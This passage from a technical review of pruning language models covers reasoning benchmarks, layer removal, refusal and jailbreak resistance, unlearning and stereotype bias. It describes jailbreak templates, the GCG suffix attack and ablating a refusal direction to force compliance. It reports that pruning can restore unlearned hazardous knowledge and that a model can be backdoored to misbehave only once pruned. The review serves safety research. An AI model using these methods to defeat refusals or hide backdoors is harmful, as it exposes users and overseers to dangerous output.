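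| Test | R1-Llama-70B, dense | 50% sparsity | R1-Qwen-32B, dense | 50% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 65.6 | 23.3 | 64.4 | 25.6 |
| Logic | 79.8 | 71.6 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| Reasoning about time | 99.9 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| Multi-step questions from memory | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for memorised knowledge than for reasoning. The pruning results support this only in part, since the Llama model lost half its score on the memory questions but almost two thirds in competition mathematics. The dense models support it better. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model matches the much larger Llama model in mathematics but answers far fewer questions from memory, though the two were also trained differently.

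Part of the damage to mathematics came from calibrating on web text, because a reasoning model spends most of its time processing its own chain of thought. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, therefore had each dense model solve problems and added its reasoning to the calibration text. These are the scores after SparseGPT removed half the weights, using about a million calibration tokens each time:

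| Model and test | Dense | Web text | Problems only | Problems and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 86.6 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 60.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, programming | 37.4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 28.3 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, programming | 51.3 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 42.4 |

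Calibrating on reasoning text helped in every row, though the AIME figures are uncertain by about 9 points because the test has only 30 problems. On problems outside the calibration set, it reduced the error in the model's activations during the chain of thought but slightly increased the error while the model read the problem. Calibrating on a model's own reasoning also worked better than using another model's. R1-Qwen-7B scored 90.0 on MATH-500 after calibration on its own reasoning and 87.6 after calibration on reasoning from the 14-billion-weight version.

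*Think Before You Prune* found the same benefit for Wanda. With half of R1-Qwen-7B's weights removed, calibrating on the model's own reasoning instead of web text raised the average over five tests from 45.4 to 56.6. Keeping only harder problems and medium-length solutions raised it to 58.0. The unpruned model scored 65.2. With SparseGPT, the corresponding averages were 50.9, 60.1 and 62.0. Calibrating on final answers without the chain of thought gave only 55.7, no better than calibrating on human-written solutions.

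Calibrating on the model's own reasoning also helped on graduate-level science questions, even though the calibration problems were all mathematical. SparseGPT lowered the science score from 40.8 to 26.6 when calibrated on web text, 24.4 on human-written mathematics and 34.8 on the model's own reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the model reasons, not just from the subject matter. But R1-Llama-8B's average score fell from 64.8 to 49.6 even with the best calibration text, so good calibration does not make every model easy to prune.

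### Longer reasoning that may never end

Pruned reasoning models often write longer answers than dense ones, which can cancel the savings from pruning. R1-Qwen-7B took 23 minutes to complete MATH-500 before pruning and 135 after SparseGPT, calibrated on web text, removed half its weights. When SparseGPT was calibrated on reasoning text instead, the model took 35 minutes. Lucas and colleagues reduced the delay by limiting answer length. At 40% sparsity and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model calibrated on reasoning text took about as long as the dense model and scored 89.8, compared with the dense model's 90.4.

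Removing whole neurons lengthens the reasoning too. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, removed about 23% of the MLP neurons in R1-Qwen-7B, using a version of Wanda's score for neurons and calibrating on the model's own reasoning:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
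| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 85.7 | +107% |
| MATH-500 | 92.9 | 89.8 | +15.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 49.5 | 35.5 | +24.8% |

Each token took about 18% less computation, but the model wrote twice as many tokens on the school problems, so it needed roughly 70% more computation in total. On MATH-500, the model lost no accuracy on the half of the problems that needed the least reasoning, but it lost 10.5 points on the fifth that needed the most.

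Some of the lost accuracy comes from models that find the answer but never stop reasoning. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave pruned models harder MATH-500 problems that the dense versions had solved. They pruned the models using SparseGPT with reasoning text, and counted an answer as correct only if the model finished within 16,384 tokens.

| Model and sparsity | Correct | Finished but wrong | Never finished |
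|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, 50% | 79.3% | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, 60% | 63.6% | 6.6% | 29.8% |

As sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, almost all the additional failures were answers that never ended. At 60% sparsity, about 40% of the unfinished MATH-500 attempts by the 7- and 14-billion-weight R1-Qwen models already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. Quadrupling the token limit hardly improved accuracy on AIME, even at 50% sparsity, where it let many more attempts finish.

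To find out why the pruned models kept going, Nguyen and colleagues gave them the dense model's reasoning up to the point where the dense model had stopped. At 50% and 60% sparsity, R1-Qwen-7B still gave the marker that ends the reasoning a probability above 92%. At 70%, this fell to about 4%. So at moderate sparsity, the model could still stop where the dense model had, but it often failed to reach a stopping point when writing on its own. After a paragraph that repeated an earlier one, the dense model repeated itself again 3% of the time, compared with 28% for the model at 50% sparsity.

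Adding a fixed adjustment to the pruned models' activations made the models finish more often and raised their accuracy without changing any weights. The adjustment was calculated from the difference between attempts that finished and attempts that looped. The pruned models therefore still had some of the ability they appeared to have lost.

Testing a pruned model with a single attempt can understate its remaining ability in coding, too. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that the 2:4 pattern sharply reduced the chance that a model's first program worked, but the model still wrote some correct programs when given 100 attempts.

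### Removing whole layers from small models

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tested a much coarser cut. They removed whole blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and an MLP layer, from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They chose the blocks whose output was most similar to their input. Llama and OLMo each lost 2 of 16 blocks, SmolLM2 lost 4 of 24, and Qwen lost 7 of 28.

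Wanda and SparseGPT remove individual weights but leave every block in place, so the losses below do not apply to those methods. The four models are also much smaller than most of those in the earlier experiments. They are not directly comparable with each other, because the researchers chose how much to cut from each so that some abilities would still be measurable.

The table shows the percentage of each dense model's score that remained after pruning. Function calling means choosing a software tool and supplying the right arguments, and structured output means writing data in a specified format.

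| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Structured output | 6 | 4 | 21 | 49 |
| Instruction following | 43 | 20 | 33 | 66 |
| Knowledge | 76 | 57 | 87 | 72 |
| Knowledge, corrected for chance | −5 | 24 | 68 | 9 |
| Refusal balance | 75 | 80 | 77 | 85 |
| Refusal balance, corrected for chance | 39 | 37 | 29 | 64 |

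Knowledge looks robust until we allow for guessing. The test has four options per question, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. The correction subtracts the chance score before comparing the models:

(pruned score − chance score) / (dense score − chance score)

Pruning cut Qwen's knowledge score from 58% to 33%. The dense model scored 33 points above chance and the pruned one 8, so only 24% of its measurable knowledge remained, compared with 57% if chance is ignored. The chance-corrected figures for Llama and OLMo are less reliable because even the dense models scored only 7 and 11 points above chance.

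Refusal balance is the average of the share of 100 unsafe requests that a model refuses and the share of 100 harmless requests that it answers. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 50%, so 50% is the chance score. After the correction, the order in which abilities fail differs more across the four models, but function calling and mathematics remain among the worst affected in each.

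The dense models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe requests, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by searching the start of each reply for typical phrases. The method agreed with a human reader on 92% of sampled replies. They did not check whether the replies not counted as refusals were harmful, and some may have been useless text.

Many of the zero scores in function calling also came from formatting errors. Only 6% of Llama's calls and none of Qwen's were in a form that software could read, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the models could still choose the right tool. Removing only one block did less harm to Llama, which kept 35% of its mathematics score and at least 75% of every other score. Qwen lost almost all of its function calling and mathematics scores after four blocks were removed.

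### What brief fine-tuning restored

Dhoka and colleagues then fine-tuned small add-on matrices in the pruned models on answers written by the dense ones. They divided the training text equally among six kinds of task, including refusing harmful requests. These are the ranges across the four models, again as percentages of the dense scores:

| Ability | After pruning | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens |
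|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0–5 | 54–97 | 62–98 |
| Structured output | 4–49 | 73–149 | 75–133 |
| Instruction following | 20–66 | 58–71 | 59–77 |
| Mathematics | 0–7 | 15–38 | 29–58 |

With fine-tuning, function calling recovered quickly and mathematics slowly. The pruned Llama even scored higher than the dense model on structured output, because fine-tuning taught it a format it had handled poorly before. The training tasks closely resembled the tests, so the recovery may be smaller on other tasks. Longer training lowered SmolLM2's function-calling score from 93% to 77% of the original.

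Refusals depended on the fine-tuning text. Dense Qwen refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning on the equal mixture brought back this excessive caution, and the model refused 59% of harmless requests. After fine-tuning on another mixture, which contained no refusal examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. The average of the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests accepted was then 72%, almost the same as the dense model's 73%, so someone who looked only at this average would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had restored the original behaviour.

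A better choice of which weights to remove can also make later training more effective. Jing and colleagues report that removing a quarter of Qwen3-8B's weights, as whole neurons, cut its AIME score from 61.4% to 2.2%. Training the pruned model to imitate the dense one raised the score to 41.7%. Calibrating the pruning on the dense model's own answers instead gave a score of 25.7% before that training and 48.5% after it.

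### How facts, reasoning and formats depend on the weights

Jin and colleagues suggest that facts fail early because each independent fact needs its own storage, so the number of weights a model needs grows with the number of facts. Learning from examples could rely on a smaller mechanism that the model reuses for every task. Comparisons of dense OPT models fit this account. Replacing the 30-billion-weight model with the 13-billion one lowered the score on recalling facts by more than 5%, while a 6.7-billion one was good enough for answering questions from a passage. Jaiswal and colleagues found that a Vicuna model with 13 billion weights, pruned to the size of the 7-billion version, did no better on MMLU than the dense 7-billion version.

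The MLP layers seem to matter most for facts. When Jin and colleagues removed 60% of the MLP weights of LLaMA-13B, it lost 14% more accuracy on factual questions than when they removed 60% of the attention weights. The MLP layers contain about twice as many weights as the attention layers, which could explain some of the gap, but the two cuts harmed learning from examples about equally. A wrong answer doesn't prove the fact is gone, since Wen and colleagues' pruned model could often still produce the right answer when they sampled it several times.

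The choice of which weights to remove strongly affects multi-step reasoning. With the same number of weights removed, Qwen3-14B solved twice as many AIME problems after calibration on reasoning text as after calibration on web text. The calibration text had a similar effect on coding after expert pruning. Factual knowledge may be harder to protect this way. Kurz and colleagues tried seven calibration languages, and none prevented a large loss of factual knowledge, though they did not try calibrating on the facts themselves.

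Long calculations would fail early even if pruning harmed every ability equally. If a solution takes 100 steps and each step goes wrong 0.5% of the time, the whole solution is right 61% of the time. If pruning raises the error rate to 1.5% per step, the whole solution is right only 22% of the time, although a test of single steps would show a drop of just one percentage point. This example exaggerates the effect, because real models can correct their mistakes. But it shows why a steep fall in mathematics scores need not mean that pruning removed a separate set of reasoning weights.

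Formats are fragile for a similar reason, because one misplaced bracket can make a whole function call unreadable. Their fast recovery suggests that much of what a model needs for function calling survives removing layers, and that a small adjustment can make it usable again. Mathematics recovers more slowly, which suggests deeper damage, or at least damage that takes more training to repair.

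## Refusal after ordinary pruning

Dhoka and colleagues found that the small chat models they tested refused far fewer harmful requests after whole blocks were removed. Running fewer experts per token affected some models but not others. But *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) found that a chat model with a modest share of its individual weights removed resisted jailbreaks better than the dense version.

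### An increase in refusals

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, substance abuse and other unlawful behaviour. They put every task into each of ten jailbreak templates, making 2,250 prompts. Four of the templates give the model a character to play, three give it another job as a distraction, and three include a claim that it is running in a special mode without the usual rules.

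The experiments covered three chat models with 7 billion weights each: Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. Only Llama-2 Chat had gone through preference training for safety. Pruning with Wanda removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers and left the MLP layers unpruned. Attention layers hold about a third of Llama-2's weights, so pruning those layers by 20% removes only about 7% of the whole model.

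Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade the replies, using 150 examples they had labelled by hand. It sorted replies into refused, incomplete and correct, and agreed with the human label on all 59 examples in a separate check. An incomplete reply attempts the task but gets it wrong or says nothing useful. They counted both incomplete and correct replies as successful jailbreaks.

At 20% sparsity, Llama-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across the five categories, but at 30% it fell below the dense model's. Vicuna, which refused much less often before pruning, improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused least, hardly changed. Hasan and colleagues concluded that light pruning helps most when a model already has thorough safety training.

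The largest gain in refusals, 8.5%, came from pruning only the attention layers. Llama-2 Chat refused less often when 20% of the weights were removed from the MLP layers or from every linear layer instead. Most people who use Wanda prune every linear layer, so they will probably see a smaller gain.

Two further tests add little support. In the first, Hasan and colleagues put requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, into their templates. The dense Llama-2 Chat failed to refuse only 21 of 5,720 prompts, so pruning could barely improve on it. The pruned model failed to refuse 14 prompts at 20% sparsity and 25 at 30%, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

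The second test used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request so that the model complies. It succeeded on 4 of 10 requests with the dense model, and on 5, 4, 0 and 4 at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. Only one of the four pruned models resisted the attack better than the dense model, and each was tested on only ten requests, but Hasan and colleagues treat the zero as a significant improvement. The same model, at 30% sparsity, had become more vulnerable to the jailbreak templates.

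### Sharper attention or a weaker model?

Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. They suggest that the dense model fits its training data too closely, and that removing its least important weights helps it cope with unusual prompts such as jailbreaks.

Their main evidence concerns attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Pruning concentrated Llama-2's attention on fewer tokens. It also very slightly increased the share of attention that ran between tokens of the harmful task instead of from the task to the surrounding template. This share peaked at 20% sparsity, as the refusal rate did, but it stayed at around 3% with or without pruning.

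The pruned model also had higher perplexity on the jailbreak prompts than the dense model, even when the two predicted the bare task about equally well. Hasan and colleagues take this as a sign that the pruned model is more sensitive to artificial text. However, if pruning had only made the model a little worse at predicting language, its perplexity might also rise most on unusual text.

Finally, they pruned simple linear regressions, removing the 30% of coefficients with the lowest Wanda scores. This lowered the error on new data in eleven of twelve settings, but by no more than about 2%. Wanda can therefore act as a regulariser, but this experiment doesn't show that it does so in a chat model faced with a jailbreak.

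Pruning may instead have increased refusals by making the model slightly less able. Jailbreak templates often give long, complicated instructions, and a model that follows them less well may fall back on its usual refusal. Botched answers can't account for the increase in refusals, because the grading counted them as successful jailbreaks. In one of the paper's examples, the pruned model also followed the template quite well before refusing. It adopted the persona of a foul-mouthed forum user and opened with the character's name as instructed.

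The benchmark scores help to test this explanation. The table gives percentages, except for perplexity:

| Model and test | Dense | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama-2 Chat, knowledge (MMLU) | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 47.0 |
| Llama-2 Chat, finding a number in a document | 52.2 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama-2 Chat, perplexity | 6.94 | 7.02 | 7.16 | 7.26 |
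| Vicuna, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Vicuna, perplexity | 6.90 | 6.95 | 7.09 | 7.16 |
| Mistral, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.2 | 27.8 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 5.94 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 5.94 |

Hasan and colleagues argue that the models' loss of ability was too small to explain the extra refusals. Llama-2 Chat's losses are indeed small at 20% sparsity. Its GSM8K score fell from 19.7% to 18.2%, which could be due to chance because the test has only 1,319 problems. At 30% sparsity the score fell to 15.5%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance.

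But the table also weakens their conclusion about safety training. Pruning left Mistral's perplexity unchanged to two decimal places, so it barely disturbed the model. This could explain why Mistral's refusals hardly changed, regardless of its safety training. The two models that refused more after pruning also lost some ability.

Lost ability can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama-2 Chat lost more ability at 30% sparsity but refused less. Perhaps light pruning mostly disrupts the model's response to the jailbreak, while heavier pruning disrupts the refusal itself. Hasan and colleagues tested only harmful tasks in the templates, so they could not tell whether the pruned model had become more cautious in general.

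### Newer models and heavier pruning

*Compressed but Compromised?*, a 2025 study, found the same pattern as Hasan and colleagues. Removing 10% to 30% of the weights made models more resistant to jailbreaks, and heavier pruning made them more vulnerable. Quantising to as few as 4 bits also increased resistance. Quantisation removes no weights, so the explanation probably isn't specific to Wanda or even to pruning. Several kinds of small change to a model may be enough to make a jailbreak fail.

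The gain does not carry over to plain requests in newer models. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave six chat models 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They used magnitude pruning to remove 10% or 20% of the weights across all the linear layers except the output head, and counted how many requests changed from refused to answered or the other way round:

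| Model | Refusals lost, 10% | Refusals gained, 10% | Refusals lost, 20% | Refusals gained, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that pruning systematically weakens refusal, but they emphasise the lost refusals and pay little attention to the new ones. Across the six models, pruning removed 28 refusals and added 35 at 10% sparsity, and removed 44 and added 40 at 20%. The overall refusal rate therefore changed little, although the outcome changed for many individual requests. At 20% sparsity, Phi-3.5-mini's number of refusals changed by only 2, but pruning changed whether it refused on 22 of the 100 requests.

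Some of these switches may come from the grading. Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine words or phrases, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", so a harmful answer with a warning attached could count as a refusal. Their experiment also differs from Hasan and colleagues' in the pruning method, the layers and the kind of prompt, so it does not directly test whether newer models gain resistance to jailbreaks.

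The evidence is more consistent at 50% sparsity. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) compared five compression methods and found that pruning to this level significantly harmed trustworthiness, while 4-bit quantisation did not. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested refusal specifically in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They removed half the weights of Llama-2 Chat 7B and Llama-3 8B Instruct, gave the pruned models 100 AdvBench requests, and searched the replies for typical refusal phrases.

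They calibrated Wanda in two ways. One calibration set contained ordinary instructions and answers, with anything related to safety taken out. The other contained harmful requests and Llama-2 Chat's refusals of them. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Plain requests | With an adversarial suffix | With altered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, dense | 16 | 9 | 27 |
| Llama-2, Wanda, ordinary text | 17 | 24 | 32 |
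| Llama-2, Wanda, refusals | 17 | 13 | 26 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| Llama-3, dense | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3, Wanda, ordinary text | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama-3, Wanda, refusals | 1 | 4 | 8 |

An adversarial suffix is a string of the kind GCG finds. Altered sampling means changing how the model picks each token. The prompts in the first and last columns lacked the markers that normally enclose a user's message, which probably explains why the dense Llama-2 did worse on plain requests than on requests with a suffix.

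Wanda with ordinary calibration text barely affected how either model handled plain requests, but it made the suffix attack much more successful. Testing only plain requests would have missed most of the damage. Magnitude pruning did far more harm to Llama-2, though some of the replies without a refusal phrase may have been useless text.

Calibrating on refusals prevented most of the increase from the suffix attack. It reduced general ability only slightly. Llama-2's average accuracy on five standard tests was 59.5%, compared with 61.2% after calibration on ordinary text, and the two Llama-3 versions scored almost the same. This fits the earlier findings that calibrating on text resembling the task gave better results for reasoning and coding. The calibration and test requests were different but came from the same collection, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request.

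*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that the damage from pruning appears rather suddenly in models that process images as well as text. It sorted replies to harmful requests into coherent refusals, incoherent output and coherent harmful answers. With Wanda, the shares of these replies changed sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity. A 4-bit version of the model gave coherent refusals to 33.9% of the requests and incoherent output for only 1.9%.

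Using another model as the judge does not always solve the grading problem. In *UniComp* (2026), an automated judge agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of replies to one set of jailbreaks. It marked a refusal as harmful because the tested model had written it with digits in place of letters, as instructed. It also failed to flag some harmful answers that lacked punctuation or were wrapped in a data format.

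The evidence on SparseGPT is more limited. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) compared ordinary SparseGPT with a version designed to reduce bias. The modified version gave fewer unsafe responses in all three model families tested, both on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on prompts meant to draw out toxic text. So the choice of what to remove also affects safety with SparseGPT. But comparing two pruned versions can't show whether light pruning with SparseGPT makes a model refuse more often than the dense model.

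The results support a gain in refusal only for jailbreak prompts and light pruning, and its size depends on the model and on which layers lose weights. The gain is not reliable enough to serve as a safety measure. Tests at 50% sparsity, the level at which most pruning papers report their main results, suggest that pruning weakens refusal.

### Protecting refusal while pruning

Besides changing the calibration text, Chhabra and Khalili tried to repair the models after pruning. They relied on earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls refusal. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Removing the activations' component along this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding the direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless ones.

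Chhabra and Khalili found that the pruned models still had such a direction, but it had shifted. They measured the shift with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was at least 0.99 after quantisation, but between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning. They argue that this shift explains why pruned models are less safe than quantised ones.

Their own results on calibration cast doubt on this explanation. For Llama-2, the similarity was 0.35 after calibration on refusals and 0.54 after calibration on ordinary text. For Llama-3, the values were 0.73 and 0.90. In both cases, the direction moved further in the model calibrated on refusals, which resisted attacks better. Part of the apparent shift may also come from the method, which often picked the pruned model's direction from a different layer or token position.

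Their repair strengthens the dense model's refusal direction, r, in one layer of the pruned model. It replaces each weight matrix W that writes to the layer's output with

W + α · r rᵀ W

where α is 0.01 or 0.02. This slightly amplifies the part of the output that points along r. For Llama-2 calibrated on ordinary text, it reduced the success of the suffix attack by 41%, from 24% to about 14%, with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the other improvements were smaller, and one attack on the magnitude-pruned model became slightly more successful. The repair also fills in some of the zeros in that layer, so the model loses part of the saving.

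Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, protect refusal during the pruning itself. Their method, published in November 2025, builds on probe pruning, which chooses the channels to remove afresh for each batch of prompts. A channel here is one input to a linear layer, together with the column of weights that it multiplies. The procedure runs as follows:

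1. Before deployment, record how active each channel is on general text, on harmless prompts and on harmful ones.
2. When a new batch arrives, run a small sample of its tokens through the next few layers.
3. Compare the channel activity with the stored records, using KL divergence.
4. If the activity is closer to the record for harmful prompts by a set margin, reserve a share of the places for the channels that are most active on harmful prompts. Fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring channels.
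5. Otherwise, keep the highest-scoring channels as usual.

The researchers tested the method on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. After the method removed 30% of the channels in the pruned layers, Llama-2 Chat refused 57% of the time, compared with 38% after ordinary probe pruning and 32% after random removal. The method also produced more refusals than probe pruning in Qwen2.5-14B and, by a smaller margin, in Gemma-3-12B.

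The method also helps pruned models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than just making them refuse everything. Patel and colleagues measured this accuracy by treating the dense model's behaviour as perfect. At the same 30% ratio, the protected version raised accuracy from 62% to 74% for Llama-2 and from 82% to 86% for Qwen. These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives somewhat different figures for Llama-2, but the protected version does better there too.

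Even so, by this measure the protected Llama-2 accepted about a quarter of the prompts it should have refused. The method also depends on recognising a harmful prompt before choosing the channels, so it would not protect refusal if a disguised prompt went undetected. Like running fewer experts per token, it saves computation but not memory.

Both the repair and the channel method assume that a direction or a set of channels can represent refusal as a whole. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* gives one reason to be cautious about this assumption. At 50% sparsity, removing 30 components that had seemed critical for refusal left the rate of coherent refusals at 32.5%, almost the same as the 32.6% after removing random components. Other experiments use pruning to search more directly for the weights behind refusal.

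Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that someone can build a model that behaves well until a user prunes it, so safety tests of the dense model do not establish that the pruned one is safe.

### Whether unlearned knowledge stays hidden

Refusal training teaches a model not to share some of its knowledge, but leaves that knowledge in place. Unlearning trains the finished model further to try to remove the knowledge itself, such as dangerous biology or copyrighted text. Pruning can partly undo unlearning. *TRACE* (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of a Llama-2 model that had unlearned a set of texts. The model's perplexity on those texts fell from 16.07 to 5.07. Pruning normally makes a model worse at predicting text, so such a large improvement suggests that pruning weakened the unlearning.

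In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) combined unlearning with Wanda and SparseGPT on Llama-3 8B, at sparsities from 25% to 75%. They concluded that compression generally hinders unlearning and that the order of the two steps matters. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. A heavily pruned model can score that low because it has lost general ability, so a low score at high sparsity does not show that unlearning succeeded.

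A course project, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, found a much stronger effect with magnitude pruning. Its author took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned facts about invented writers and used three unlearning methods to make it forget some of them. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 99% to between 3% and 9%. After the author removed the smallest 30% of the weights, the probability rose back above 93% with all three methods, and general ability was largely intact. This was the author's first project in the field, so the size of the effect needs confirmation.

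The project also suggests a cause. The unlearning methods changed the weights only slightly, and their largest changes fell disproportionately on small weights, which magnitude pruning removes first. If this is right, the facts had remained in the model, and pruning removed the small changes that had suppressed them.

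## Stereotyped answers after pruning

To test whether pruning also weakens the effect of a chat model's training to avoid stereotypes, researchers often use BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In one of its stories, a grandson and his grandfather are outside a Walmart trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "can't be determined". The story doesn't contain the answer, so "can't be determined" is correct, and a model that picks the grandfather is probably relying on a stereotype. A second version of the story adds a sentence that settles the question.

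### Three models and 12,148 questions

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, put 12,148 of the unsettled questions to three chat models, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights). The questions concerned age, gender identity, race, religion and social class. Rath and Maliakkal removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights in the linear layers, choosing them at random, by magnitude or with Wanda. Each model answered every question five times, with a little randomness in the choice of words.

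Their stereotype score is the share of readable answers that pick the stereotyped person. The ideal is 0, and a model that guesses among the three options scores about 0.333. These are the results for Wanda, with perplexity measured on text used for instruction training:

| Model | Perplexity, dense | 50% | 70% | Stereotype score, dense | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.332 |
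| Mistral-7B | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.405 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.381 |

In the most striking case, pruning Mistral to 50% sparsity raised its perplexity by only 3.5% but its stereotype score by 84%. The score rose in all five categories and was highest for age (0.617) and social class (0.585).

Rath and Maliakkal also looked at the questions on which the dense model had never picked the stereotyped answer in five attempts. After Wanda removed 70% of the weights, Gemma picked it at least once on 59% of these questions, Mistral on 55% and Phi on 48%. With 50% removed, the figures were 1%, 41% and 8%.

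A question counts as changed if even one of its five answers is stereotyped, so these figures can be high without a consistent prejudice. A model that guessed independently each time would pick the stereotyped answer at least once on 87% of the questions. The count also leaves out changes in the other direction. At 50% sparsity, Phi gave new stereotyped answers to 8% of the questions it had handled well, yet its overall score fell slightly, so it must have improved on others. Light pruning similarly changed many individual refusal outcomes but hardly changed the total.

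The pruned models were no smaller or faster than the dense ones. Gemma took up 18.52 gigabytes at every sparsity, because the usual file formats store a zero like any other number. It took about 0.455 seconds per question on Apple chips with Apple's MLX software, with or without pruning, and pruning didn't speed up the other two models either. Rath and Maliakkal did not test the 2:4 pattern, which these chips can't speed up.

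### Does better pruning hide more bias?

Rath and Maliakkal argue that Wanda is more dangerous than cruder methods because the pruned model's fluency hides the damage. Random pruning pushed Mistral's perplexity past 41,000 at 30% sparsity, and nobody would deploy that model. Models pruned with Wanda still look healthy in some respects at 70%. Gemma gave an unreadable answer 4% of the time after Wanda and 58% of the time after magnitude pruning, so a check for well-formed answers alone would pass the Wanda-pruned model.

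If the argument held generally, Wanda should combine the lowest perplexity with the highest stereotype score. The table shows the score for each method at 50% sparsity, averaged over the five categories, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model | Random | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.328 (5.5 million) | 0.062 (54.05) | 0.065 (13.10) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.333 (98,000) | 0.411 (6.29) | 0.519 (4.52) |
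| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.324 (48 million) | 0.336 (37.45) | 0.144 (5.66) |

Only Mistral fits this pattern. Gemma's scores with Wanda and magnitude pruning were close to each other and to the dense model's score. For Phi, Wanda was clearly the safer choice, since magnitude pruning raised the score to chance level. Higher perplexity also didn't reliably indicate more stereotyped answers. Under Wanda, perplexity rose by 47% for Gemma and 28% for Phi, but neither model gave more stereotyped answers overall.

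At 70% sparsity, all three models scored well above their dense versions, but perplexity also rose by 63% for Mistral, 337% for Phi and 657% for Gemma, and increases that large are a clear warning sign. Only one model at one sparsity therefore supports the strongest form of the claim, that good pruning can greatly increase bias while leaving perplexity nearly unchanged. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but not that it usually happens with Wanda.

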